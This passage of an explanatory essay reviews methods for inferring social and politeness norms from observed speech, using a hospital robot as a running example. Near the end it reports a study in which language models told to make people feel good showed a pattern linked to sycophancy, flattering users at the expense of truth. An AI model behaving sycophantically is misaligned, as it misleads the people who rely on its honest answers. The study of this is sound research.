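Some speakers are rude and others make mistakes, and how much this distorts the norms an agent learns depends on its learning method. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented in 2013) describes a method that learns only from compliant behaviour. It starts with a list of every possible obligation and removes any that an observed agent fails to fulfil. A single breach therefore removes a real obligation permanently, so if one tired porter on the ward left out "please", the learner could drop the obligation to say it.

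Such lapses are common enough to matter because people vary widely in their pragmatic abilities (Mayn, 2026). Listeners make some allowance for this variation. *Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference* (2017) reports that some listeners were more tolerant of under-informative remarks from non-native speakers. This tolerance did not appear in a separate speeded task, so it may take time or effort.

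Speakers also break a norm on purpose to convey something they would rather not say. In an example from Grice, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy. An agent that treated the letter as an ordinary reference would wrongly learn that references should be short and avoid the subject of the job.

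The formulas in the Pragmatic Parliament can handle this case if the agent works out the hidden meaning first. The letter then gets credit for informativeness, because the verdict on the pupil is one of the beliefs the writer intends to convey, and scores zero for directness. The agent would learn, correctly, that people who write references put bad news indirectly. But the agent has to understand the letter before it can learn this, and a newcomer may not know enough to understand it.

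A speaker's role can cause a different sort of error. A sergeant would normally say "Move out, double-time!" to recruits, but a recruit who said it to the sergeant would be in trouble. The appropriateness assumption is true of the sergeant, but the recruit would be wrong to think that the same weights apply to his own speech.

### Usual practice and approved practice

The hardest case is a habit that nearly everyone in a group has but the group disapproves of. Suppose the staff on a ward refer to patients by bed number, as in "Bed 4 wants some water", though all of them would agree, if asked, that they shouldn't. An observer would hear bed numbers used this way many times a day from people in every role.

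In *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone (2018) distinguish descriptive norms from prescriptive ones. A descriptive norm is what people in a community generally do, and to follow it they need only know what is common and tend to conform. A prescriptive norm is a stronger expectation about what people ought to do, and those who break it feel guilty and can expect punishment. Under the appropriateness assumption, descriptive norms are evidence of prescriptive ones.

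Inferring what people approve of from what they commonly say is often reasonable, since people usually do much of what they think they should. A common practice can also acquire moral force over time. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of grammar, whose conventions many people defend with moral fervour even though they are in principle arbitrary. But when people commonly speak in ways they don't approve of, hearing more of them makes the inference worse. Individual slips tend to cancel out, but a shared bad habit looks better established with each additional speaker who has it.

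Tan and Ong did not model descriptive norms, because an observer can learn those directly by watching, and they called how people get from what is usual to what is required a separate question. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods of identifying norms, describes work that distinguishes norms that a group explicitly reinforces from those that merely emerge from behaviour. To make that distinction, an observer has to attend to how others react to an utterance as well as how often people say it.

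### Filtering by role and learning from sanctions

The simplest way to handle the sergeant's case is for the observer to learn only from speakers in its own role. This leaves it with less data, as happened to the simulated agents who each had one example from which to learn their obligations. It is also a problem for the first robot on a ward, since nobody else there has its role. Its designer would have to choose the closest human role, perhaps a porter's, and could choose wrongly.

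Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, suggested going by trust as well. An observer could presume that trustworthy agents normally comply, and discount the rebukes of anyone who often rebukes trustworthy people. They left this for future work, but they did build and test a way of using sanctions as evidence. It needs three probabilities: that someone notices a breach (p_obs), that someone who notices it responds with a sanction (p_sanc), and that someone punishes an agent for no good reason, for instance out of malice (p_pun). The chance of a sanction after a breach is then:

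P(sanction | breach) = p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

If there is no breach, the chance of a sanction is p_pun. Cranefield and colleagues set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. A sanction then follows 98 per cent of breaches and 1 per cent of acceptable acts, so a sanction is strong evidence of a breach. The absence of a sanction is also strong evidence, at about 50 to 1, that there was no breach.

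These values suit a society where people object to almost every breach they notice, but people on a ward let a lot of rudeness pass. If they sanctioned only one in ten of the breaches they noticed, then by the same formula a rebuke would count about 11 to 1 in favour of a breach, while silence would count only 1.1 to 1 against. An observer that overestimated how often people object would therefore take silence for approval, and would never learn that calling a patient "Bed 4" is wrong if nobody complained.

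Sanctions have other limits as a source of evidence. Oren and Meneguzzi point out that sanctions are scarce where most people comply. The observer must also recognise them, which can be hard when they are indirect. The guests at Grice's tea party, for example, conveyed their disapproval by talking about the weather. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that even when sanctions are obvious, current language models learn much more from those they receive than from those they see others receive.

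### Weighting by acceptance

A group's approval can show in what it welcomes as well as in what it punishes. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, used this idea to train language models for online communities, where members reply to some posts, upvote or share them, and ignore or remove others. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
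2. For a new post, find the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and collect the replies that the community accepted.
3. Score each candidate reply by how close it lies to those accepted replies.
4. Treat the higher-scoring of two candidates as the preferred one, and train the language model on such pairs. The training method, direct preference optimization, normally needs people to choose the better reply.

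The score in the third step is a density:

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ K(x, x_j)

Here x is the candidate's embedding, the x_j are the embeddings of the k accepted replies, and K measures closeness, falling towards zero as distance grows. A reply scores highly if the community has accepted many similar replies in similar situations.

Gerard and Volkova first checked the score against votes on Reddit. For pairs of replies to the same post, they measured how often the reply with the higher density was also the one that members had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the score with a model trained on people's stated preferences:

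| Reddit community | Density score correct | Trained model correct |
|---|---|---|
| askhr | 71% | 75% |
| askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| askculinary | 57% | 72% |
| askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |

The score was more accurate where voters agreed more strongly. When Gerard and Volkova compared each candidate with a random sample of replies from the whole community, accuracy fell in all seven communities, and in two it was close to guessing. This suggests that what counts as a good reply depends on the kind of question, even within one forum.

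The test also roughly measures how often usual practice differs from approved practice. The pool of earlier replies included those that voters had liked less, so the density measured how typical a reply was, while the votes measured whether people approved of it. The more typical reply was the less popular one in 28 to 43 per cent of pairs. Some of these mismatches must come from close votes and the crudeness of the measure, but they are still a reason not to treat what is common as what people want.

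Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities without labelled preferences: eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a conflict. The collections ranged from about 43,000 posts on Twitter to 9.2 million on Reddit. Three language models judged the replies for relevance and authenticity. They chose the new method's replies over those of an unadapted model in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons, and over those of a model given community examples in its prompt in 60 to 66 per cent.

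Taking acceptance into account probably improves on plain imitation, but not by much. The most telling comparison is with a model trained only to imitate the community's posts, which is roughly the appropriateness assumption without weighting. The new method won only 54 to 58 per cent of the time. For the Reddit support groups, the paper's text gives 58.8 per cent but its table gives 53.8 per cent, which would be a very small advantage. Experts also judged 200 examples, with three experts for each community. They agreed with one another only moderately, and the language models' judgments matched the experts' majority 78 per cent of the time.

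The score is unreliable when no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one discussion of whether pharmacies could safely supply a weight-loss drug, an irrelevant definition of the keto diet scored higher than a question about the drug's supply.

A more serious risk is that the method learns whatever the community rewards. If members of an eating-disorder forum applauded advice on how to fast, a model trained this way would learn to give it. Gerard and Volkova say that any correction has to come from outside, for example by filtering the data or checking the model's output. People could also manipulate the signal by coordinating their votes, and it leaves out members who only read or have already left. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". They recommend the method only for stable communities with established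 norms and values that fit the purpose, and say that without consent and oversight it should be used only for analysis.

The method doesn't produce criterion weights, because a reply may be popular for being correct, kind or funny, and the density mixes these reasons. An observer could still use acceptance to decide how much each overheard utterance should count when it infers the weights, though Gerard and Volkova did not try this. A ward also has no upvotes, so the observer would have to judge acceptance by signs such as whether the listener helped willingly.

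### Allowing for a share of inappropriate utterances

An observer can also keep all the data and assume that some of it is bad. Suppose that with probability e a speaker picks at random from the n candidate utterances, and otherwise follows the speaker model. The probability of an utterance u, given the weights w, is then:

P(u | w) = (1 − e) × S(u | w) + e/n

S(u | w) is the probability that the speaker model gives to u. In the Pragmatic Parliament, which has four candidates, a single stray "Could you plug me in, please?" would rule out weights that select "Plug me in" if the extra term were left out. With the term included and e set to 0.1, those weights give "Plug me in" a probability of 0.925 and each of the other candidates 0.025. The stray remark then favours weights that select it by 37 to 1, and the next "Plug me in" cancels this out.

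Cranefield and colleagues used a rule of this kind for agents that travel between points on a network. With a fixed probability, an agent chooses among the routes that comply with a norm, and otherwise it chooses among all routes. They tested the rule together with their treatment of sanctions, at rates of non-compliance from 1 to 100 per cent. At 1 per cent non-compliance, the observer was willing to use 43 per cent of the permitted routes after seeing one journey and 96 per cent after seeing twenty. At 60 per cent non-compliance, it was still willing to use 81 per cent after seeing twenty. Two older methods, including Oren and Meneguzzi's, ended at or near zero in the same tests, though the norms were expressed in a form that suited the new method.

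The observer mostly learned what it was allowed to do and was worse at avoiding breaches. After twenty journeys in the most law-abiding society, about 35 per cent of the routes it chose still broke a norm, almost as many as after one journey.

The formula also treats inappropriate utterances as random, which fits slips of the tongue much better than it fits a consultant who snaps at junior doctors every morning or a whole ward that says "Bed 4". Giving each speaker a separate e would help with the consultant if the observer had some other reason to distrust him, but not with the ward, where even the people the observer has most reason to trust say "Bed 4".

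## Inferring the weights from observed utterances

A speaker model predicts an utterance from criterion weights. An observer must do the reverse and infer the weights from the utterance. Suppose a new robot on a hospital ward hears patients ask nurses to plug in their powered wheelchairs. The patients' role is the closest the robot can find to its own. The robot knows the four candidate utterances and assumes that what it hears is appropriate. It can discard every hypothesis about the weights that predicts a different utterance, assign each hypothesis a probability, or search for the weights whose predictions come closest to everything it has heard.

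### Discarding hypotheses that do not fit

In the voting system of Gervits and colleagues, directness, brevity and politeness have d, b and p votes respectively. A candidate utterance certainly wins if it beats the other three head to head. "Plug me in" beats them all when d and b are both larger than p. An observer who hears it can infer that politeness probably matters least, but cannot tell whether directness matters more than brevity. "Could you plug me in, please?" beats all its rivals when p is larger than d and b combined.

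These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the Schulze method can also choose a candidate that ties or loses some of its contests. There are 27 ways to give each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Measuring victories by their margins gives these counts:

| Utterance heard | Condition for beating every rival | Weightings that meet it | Weightings where it wins alone | Weightings where it wins or ties for first |
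|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plug me in" | d > p and b > p | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| "Could you plug me in?" | b > p > d | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| "Could you plug me in, please?" | p > d + b | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| "Plug me in, please" | p > b and d > b + p | 0 | 1 | 5 |

For example, weights of 3 for directness and 2 each for brevity and politeness select "Plug me in" alone, although brevity doesn't outweigh politeness. A candidate that loses a contest can at best tie for first with weights this small, but it can win outright with larger ones, as "Could you plug me in?" does when d is 3, b is 4 and p is 5. An observer who kept only the weights in the third column would therefore discard many that could have produced the utterance.

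The last column also shows how much each utterance narrows the search. "Plug me in" rules out only 10 of the 27 weightings, while "Plug me in, please" rules out 22. Only one weighting selects "Plug me in, please" and no other utterance. It puts directness first, politeness second and brevity last, an ordering that Gervits and colleagues did not include in their demonstration.

Elimination never discards the true weights if speakers always follow the model, but real speakers are less regular. If the robot hears all four sentences in one morning, the only weighting left is 2 for directness, 1 for brevity and 2 for politeness, which produces a four-way tie. The robot would conclude that the ward's norms are perfectly balanced, although it is much more likely that some patients are politer than others. If it measured victories by winning votes instead of margins, it would have no hypothesis left.

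### Learning a ranking from winning forms

Linguists had worked on a similar problem long before 2017. Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993, holds that all languages share the same constraints, such as "syllables begin with a consonant", and differ only in which constraint takes priority when two conflict. A child learning a language therefore has to work out the ranking. Trying every ranking is impractical when there are many constraints, since even ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

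Tesar and Smolensky (2000), in their book *Learnability in Optimality Theory*, solved this with a procedure called constraint demotion. It relies on the fact that a form can only be grammatical by beating its competitors. When a learner hears one form, it can infer that all the other ways of expressing the same content lost, so each positive example comes with a supply of negative ones. For each pair of a winner and a loser, the learner does the following:

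1. Cancel the violations that the two forms have in common.
2. Find the constraints that the loser still violates and those that the winner still violates.
3. Move the winner's violated constraints down the ranking until one of the loser's stands above them.

Tesar and Smolensky emphasize in the abstract of their 1998 article, also called *Learnability in optimality theory*, that the procedure doesn't depend on what the constraints are about, so it can be tried on pragmatic criteria. For example, the winner might be "Could you plug me in, please?" It is worse than "Could you plug me in?" on brevity but better on politeness, so politeness must rank above brevity. It ties with "Plug me in, please" on brevity because both have the same number of modifiers. It is worse on directness but better on politeness, so politeness must also rank above directness. These comparisons don't determine how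 directness and brevity rank against each other.

Constraint demotion assumes strict priority, where lower constraints can never combine to overrule a higher one, but in the Parliament they can. With weights of 3 for directness, 4 for brevity and 5 for politeness, the speaker says "Could you plug me in?" A learner using constraint demotion would compare this with the version ending in "please" and wrongly conclude that brevity ranks above politeness. The two models agree when each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, as with 4, 2 and 1.

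Tied constraints and contradictory evidence also cause problems. Boersma found that a version of the procedure that learns from its own errors can fail when it leaves constraints tied and pools their violations. Treating a tie as a free choice between the possible orders fixed this in simulations. Contradictory evidence is harder to handle. "Plug me in" requires politeness to rank below directness and brevity, and "Could you plug me in, please?" requires the opposite, so no ranking satisfies both. A learner that kept hearing both would keep reversing its ranking.

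The choice of competitors also affects how hard it is to find a ranking. Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, sped up the search for a ranking under which each heard form beats or ties one particular competitor. Finding a ranking under which it beats every possible competitor is harder. The difference matters little with four candidates, but a real request could take any number of forms.

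Tesar and Smolensky also dealt with a circularity that any listener faces. A learner needs the grammar to interpret what it hears, but has to learn the grammar from those interpretations. For example, "Could you plug me in?" is evidence about how people make requests only if it is a request, and not a question about whether the nurse has the right cable. In their solution, the learner guesses a grammar, uses it to interpret the data, improves the grammar using those interpretations, and then interprets the data again. They tested this on systems of word stress, but nobody seems to have tried it on politeness.

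### Giving each hypothesis a probability

An observer that expects exceptions can use Bayes' rule, as Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents did to learn norms. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about the weights by the probability the speaker model gives the utterance under those weights. The exponential rule from the Rational Speech Act framework suits this method because it gives every candidate some probability.

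Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. On a brisk ward, the weights are 2 for directness, 1 for brevity and 1 for politeness. On a courteous ward, they are 1, 1 and 5. Suppose also that the face threats, from the bluntest sentence to the most polite, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. A sentence's score is then d if it is direct, minus b if it contains "please", minus p times its face threat. On the brisk ward, "Plug me in" scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and "Could you plug me in, please?" scores −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. Turning the scores into probabilities, with α equal to 1, gives:

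| Utterance | Brisk ward | Courteous ward |
|---|---|---|
| "Plug me in" | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| "Plug me in, please" | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| "Could you plug me in?" | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| "Could you plug me in, please?" | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Now the robot hears a patient say "Could you plug me in, please?" This is about seven times as likely on the courteous ward as on the brisk one, so the probability of the courteous hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the robot allows for a fifth of all utterances being random picks from the four candidates, it rises only to 0.80. The table below continues the example with two more patients:

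| What the robot has heard | Courteous, no random utterances | Courteous, a fifth random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One patient: "Could you plug me in, please?" | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| A second patient says the same | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| A third patient says "Plug me in" | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The third patient lowers the robot's confidence but doesn't change its conclusion. Elimination would have left neither hypothesis after three patients, because under the voting rule the courteous weights select only "Could you plug me in, please?" and the brisk weights select only the two commands.

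The calculation treats the patients as independent. If the second patient was copying the first, or if they are a married couple with the same habits, the second request adds less evidence than the table suggests. The answer also depends on which hypotheses the robot started with. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so even if the ward's true weights are quite different from both hypotheses, the robot will still become confident in whichever predicts better.

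### Matching the whole pattern of behaviour

Scheutz, one of the three people behind the 2017 proposal, later built an algorithm that learns weights from observed behavior. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) applies it to movement instead of speech. The agent knows a list of norms and must infer how much each one matters to a demonstrator who can't satisfy them all.

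The norms are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always be in the good cell" or "never be in the bad cell". When norms conflict, the demonstrator may suspend one for some time steps, but incurs a penalty. The penalty for violating a norm is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the behaviour to comply, with later steps counting for less. The demonstrator tries to keep the weighted sum of these penalties over all norms low.

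The algorithm looks for weights that make the predicted behaviour as similar as possible to the observed behaviour. It measures the difference by relative entropy:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is how often the observer saw choice x, and Q(x) is the probability the model gave it. The result is zero if P and Q match exactly, and grows when people often make choices that are unlikely under the model.

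Suppose the robot on the ward has heard ten requests: six of "Could you plug me in, please?", three of "Could you plug me in?" and one of "Plug me in". Using natural logarithms, the relative entropy is 1.50 for the brisk weights and 0.15 for the courteous ones, so the courteous weights fit much better. With real frequencies, this method always agrees with choosing the weights that make the observed utterances most probable. The ten requests are about 790,000 times more probable under the courteous weights than under the brisk ones. Unlike Bayesian updating, the search returns one best set of weights and doesn't indicate how uncertain it is.

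Kasenberg and Scheutz did not use real frequencies, however. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state, list the actions that the demonstrator took there at least once, and treat them as equally acceptable.
2. Using the current weights, compute the expected cost of every action in every state.
3. Turn the costs into probabilities with an exponential rule, exp(−β × cost), so that cheaper actions are more likely. A large β (beta) makes the predicted agent almost always choose the cheapest.
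4. Compute the relative entropy in each state the demonstrator visited, and add these up, with later steps counting for less.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the total, keeping them non-negative and making them sum to 1. Then return to step 2.

Step 1 makes sense if the demonstrator never makes mistakes, as Kasenberg and Scheutz assumed, but it would be a poor choice for overheard speech. In the example with ten requests, the single "Plug me in" would count as much as the six most polite requests combined. The courteous weights would still fit better, but the gap in relative entropy would shrink from 1.36 to 0.44.

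They tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner. The good cell was in the top-left corner, and the bad cell lay directly between the two. Moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. For each of four sets of weights, the learner watched ten episodes of ten steps. The learner's list of norms contained the two real ones and their two false opposites, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

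| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | What the demonstrator did | Recovered weights | Weight on the false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | Went straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Went through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Went round by the right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Ignored the good cell and avoided the bad one | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

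In the first three cases, the recovered weights led the learner to behave exactly as the demonstrator would, even in cells where it had never seen the demonstrator. In the fourth, the learner wrongly concluded that the demonstrator wanted to stay out of the good cell, when the demonstrator just cared much more about avoiding the bad one. This made the learner's policy wrong in some cells. For example, from the bad cell it would have stepped right instead of up into the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspected that β was too low, and found that raising it generally gave better results but took longer.

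A listener could make the same error. Someone who never says "please" on a busy ward may dislike the word, or may have something more urgent to attend to.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz called this impractical for real systems. One reason is that at every step the agent considers every combination of norms it might suspend: 16 combinations for four norms and about a million for twenty. An agent that only has to explain a choice between a few sentences can avoid most of this computation by scoring each sentence with a simple sum. Someone would still have to supply the list of criteria, just as Kasenberg and Scheutz supplied the list of norms.

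### Why behaviour gives ranges of weights

Even in the successful cases, the algorithm did not recover the exact weights. It returned 0.668 and 0.332 instead of 0.50 and 0.50, because both pairs lead to the same behaviour. The demonstrator goes straight through the bad cell when the weight on avoiding it is less than about 1.82 times the weight on reaching the good one. At ratios between 1.82 and 9.5 it goes through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 it takes the longer way round. An observer can infer from the path which of these ranges the ratio falls in, but not its exact value.

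Multiplying all the weights by the same number also changes nothing in this model or in the Parliament, so only their proportions matter. Under the exponential rule, however, scaling up the weights makes the speaker more consistent, as does raising α. An observer that sees a very consistent speaker therefore can't tell whether the weights are large or α is high.

A noisy speaker might seem to give away more, since the observer can also learn from how often each sentence occurs. This helps, but it may not be enough. With the face threats used above, adding "please" always lowers the threat by 0.2, and turning a command into a question always lowers it by 0.5. The frequencies of the four sentences then depend on only two quantities:

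- d − 0.5p, which determines how often people choose a command over a question
- b − 0.2p, which determines how often they leave out "please"

Two equations can't determine three unknown weights. The brisk weights of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.5 and 0.8, but so do weights of 4 for directness, 1.8 for brevity and 5 for politeness. A speaker would say each of the four sentences just as often with either set, so the robot couldn't learn whether politeness has a weight of 1 or 5, however long it listened. Requiring the weights to sum to 1, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did, would determine them only if the robot also knew α.

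The robot needs to hear a different request. Suppose the patients ask a nurse to fetch a charger from another floor, and this larger favour doubles every face threat. Someone with the brisk weights would still use the plain command about 47 per cent of the time and the most polite wording about 10 per cent of the time. For someone with weights of 4, 1.8 and 5, those figures would be 12 and 40 per cent. The two speakers sounded identical when asking for a small favour, but the larger one makes them easy to tell apart.

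This only works if the weights stay the same while the face threats change. If the patients ask a consultant instead of a nurse, the face threat rises, but the consultant's authority may also change how much politeness counts, in which case the robot's new equations would contain new unknowns.

### Which utterances are most informative

How informative an utterance is depends on how much its probability differs between the hypotheses the observer is comparing. Between the brisk and courteous wards, "Could you plug me in, please?" shifts the odds by a factor of 7.2, "Plug me in" by 6.2, and "Could you plug me in?" by 3.2. "Plug me in, please" shifts them by only 2.8, although it was the most informative sentence of all in the count of 27 weightings.

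An agent can learn about the weights from an utterance only when the criteria conflict. If one wording is the most direct, the briefest and the most polite, every set of positive weights will favour it, so hearing it reveals nothing about them. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that an agent could pose new dilemmas to people and learn from their answers, instead of waiting for a revealing conflict to come up.

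Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on how much people's own words reveal, in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player had a hidden set of eight preferences, such as liking JetBlue or disliking stops, each with a weight from −1 to 1. In each round, both players saw three flights, and the first player could describe the one they wanted. The second player had to book that flight, and in later rounds could either ask for another description or guess. The game produced 2,568 utterances.

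Lin and colleagues then used a model to infer the weights by Bayesian updating, one utterance at a time. They modeled speakers as choosing words partly to get the right flight booked now and partly to describe what they like in general. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the choice of flight could reflect a preference for JetBlue or for expensive flights. The wording suggests that the speaker cared about the airline, since they could have said "the expensive flight".

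The inferred weights were tested on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. The full model picked the best flight 59.1 per cent of the time. A version that learned only from which flight people meant reached 52.8 per cent, and one that learned only from how they described their preferences reached 57.8 per cent. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would give 60.2 per cent. Utterances therefore carry information about the weights, but people left much of that information out even when they were trying to be understood.

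People tended to mention their strongest preferences and repeat them in later rounds, so their wording was most useful at the start. Their choice of flight kept adding information about features they hadn't mentioned. Some remarks remained ambiguous. A person who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be specifying which cheap flight they mean.

A robot observing a ward has one disadvantage compared with a partner in the game. The players earned points when their partner learned their preferences, but patients talking to nurses have no reason to make their weights clear to the robot.

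### What a wrong speaker model costs

All these methods assume that the observer knows how speakers turn weights into words. Two papers by the same group examined what happens when the observer doesn't. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value depended on its colour and texture. A guide could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spotted mushrooms are worth +1. Some tourists would visit only the patch in front of them, while others would also visit one or three more patches that the guide couldn't see.

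The number of patches a speaker has in mind is called the horizon. It matters because an instruction meant for one patch may be bad advice in the next. Ninety-nine participants produced 2,772 utterances, and as expected they preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. Sumers and colleagues then compared listeners that made different assumptions about the horizon, by how well each would do on average in future patches:

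| Listener's assumption about the speaker | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| None: takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Thinks only of the present patch | 0.83 |
| Always has four patches in mind | 0.91 |
| Has the horizon that the experiment set | 0.93 |
| Has an unknown horizon, inferred together with the values | 0.94 |

A listener that always picked the best mushroom would average 1.75. The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was told it. The difference is statistically significant, and Sumers and colleagues attribute it to participants not following the theory perfectly. This is a reason for an observer to also infer uncertain parts of the speaker model instead of fixing them in advance.

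A wrong assumption about the speaker's horizon can even make a listener do worse than one that takes words literally. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues found this in simulations where the speaker was thinking only of the present patch but the listener assumed a longer horizon and so generalised too far. In the experiment with people, the listener that always assumed four patches still beat the literal one on average, but many of the speakers did have several patches in mind.

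People in the experiment almost always told the truth, but the speaker model assumed that they would exaggerate if it helped the tourist, for instance by saying a feature was worth +2 when it was worth +1. Reasoning about the speaker raised the average reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions, because the listener corrected for exaggeration that wasn't there. A robot that assumed every patient was being politer than necessary would make the same kind of mistake, and would underestimate how much politeness people on the ward expect.

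Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, studied a related mismatch with simulated speakers who describe one of several coloured shapes. Some speakers assumed a listener who takes words literally, so they gave fuller descriptions. Others assumed a listener who would reason about what they had left unsaid, so they were briefer. The researchers trained listeners on each kind of speaker and tested them all with the more explicit kind:

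| Listener | Learned from explicit speakers | Learned from concise speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes words literally | 80.7% correct | 79.1% correct |
| Reasons about the speaker | 84.8% correct | 83.2% correct |

Listeners that reasoned about the speaker did better than those that didn't, and both kinds learned more from explicit speakers. The listeners were learning word meanings rather than speakers' weights, so the result bears only indirectly on norms. It suggests that a newcomer may learn more slowly among people who know one another well and leave a lot unsaid.

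### Fitting weights to language models

Murthy and colleagues did this kind of inference on a large scale, with language models as the speakers. They took Yoon and colleagues' polite-speech model, which has weights for informing, being kind and looking good, and used Bayesian inference to find the weights that best explained what the language models said. They also estimated α and φ, the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. When φ is 1, the speaker wants to look purely informative, and when it is 0, purely kind.

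Each language model read 13 short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on something, such as a cake. The story gave the speaker's true opinion in stars, and the language model chose one of the eight answers that Yoon and colleagues had offered people. Ten combinations of names for each story gave 130 responses for each number of stars. The researchers used 80 per cent of the responses to fit the weights and kept the rest for testing. They also asked each language model whether, for example, a speaker who gave a cake two stars thought it was "good". Without this check, loose use of the word "good" would have looked like kindness.

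The commercial models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so several newer generations have replaced them. The researchers tested versions with no, low and medium extended reasoning. They ran each version with no stated goal and with instructions to be informative, to make the person feel good, or to do both.

The recovered weights moved in the expected directions. Telling a model to be informative raised its weight on information and its φ. Telling it to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the weight on looking good. People given the same goals shifted in some of the same ways, but much less. For example, φ was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind. In models without a stated goal, a low amount of reasoning raised φ by 0.23 on average, and a medium amount by 0.21.

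When told to make people feel good, the language models had low weights on both information and kindness, a high weight on looking good, and a low φ. In the speaker model, this combination describes a speaker who is trying to appear kind more than to please the listener. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users at the expense of the truth. They did not test models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a better check.

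The study also tracked two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as they were trained on preferences from people or other models. Each model was trained on two sets of preference data with two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, so the original model seemed to matter more than the data or the method.

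On held-out responses, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random. The inference therefore captures a real pattern, but random weights are a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that these three goals are the right ones for a language model, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe it better. If so, the fitted weights would be misleading in the same way as weights inferred by an observer who left out one of a speaker's goals.

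The language models also chose from a fixed set of options, which is much easier to analyse than ordinary speech. Murthy and colleagues had difficulty extending the method to open-ended answers. Smaller models could not generate alternatives that covered the full range of opinions, and using the models' own probabilities for those alternatives caused further technical problems. A robot on a ward would face this difficulty with every sentence it overheard, because it would have to work out what else the patient could have said.

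## Judging when two social settings are similar

Suppose the robot has inferred the weights behind patients' requests to nurses on its ward. It now has to ask for a charger in the hospital pharmacy, where it has never heard anyone make a request. It could reuse the ward's weights or infer new ones from the requests it hears there. If it reuses weights too freely, it may talk to a rushed pharmacist the way patients talk to a nurse at bedtime. If it is too cautious about reusing them, it will have only a handful of overheard requests to learn from in each setting it enters.

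Gervits and colleagues wanted the robot to reuse weights in "similar" contexts, but did not define similarity. The robot could use at least three rules:

- **The same named setting:** weights learned on one hospital ward apply on any hospital ward.
- **Shared context factors:** weights learned under time pressure apply wherever there is time pressure, on a ward or in a restaurant kitchen.
- **The same group of people:** weights learned from these nurses and patients apply wherever they talk to one another.

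These rules often give conflicting results. When a patient's heart stops, the setting has the same name and people, but there is suddenly time pressure and potential for harm. When the nurses go to lunch together, only the people stay the same.

### The same named setting

The 2017 demonstration attached one ordering of the criteria to each named scene. Lockshin and Williams (2020), in *We Need to Start Thinking Ahead*, raised three objections. A name doesn't explain which features of a setting make people talk as they do. The method also doesn't let norms vary within a setting, so a hospital ward would have the same weights during a cardiac arrest as at teatime. Finally, the method is hard to extend to new settings.

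More precise names for settings, such as "a ward during an emergency", would let the norms vary, but would leave the robot with less evidence for each name. In *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) studied how a robot could learn what people mean by indirect speech acts. They used Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty about a rule by an interval between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the support for the rule, and the distance from the upper limit to 1 is the support against it. The width of the interval represents ignorance, so it can show this lack of evidence. A rule with no evidence either way has the interval [0, 1].

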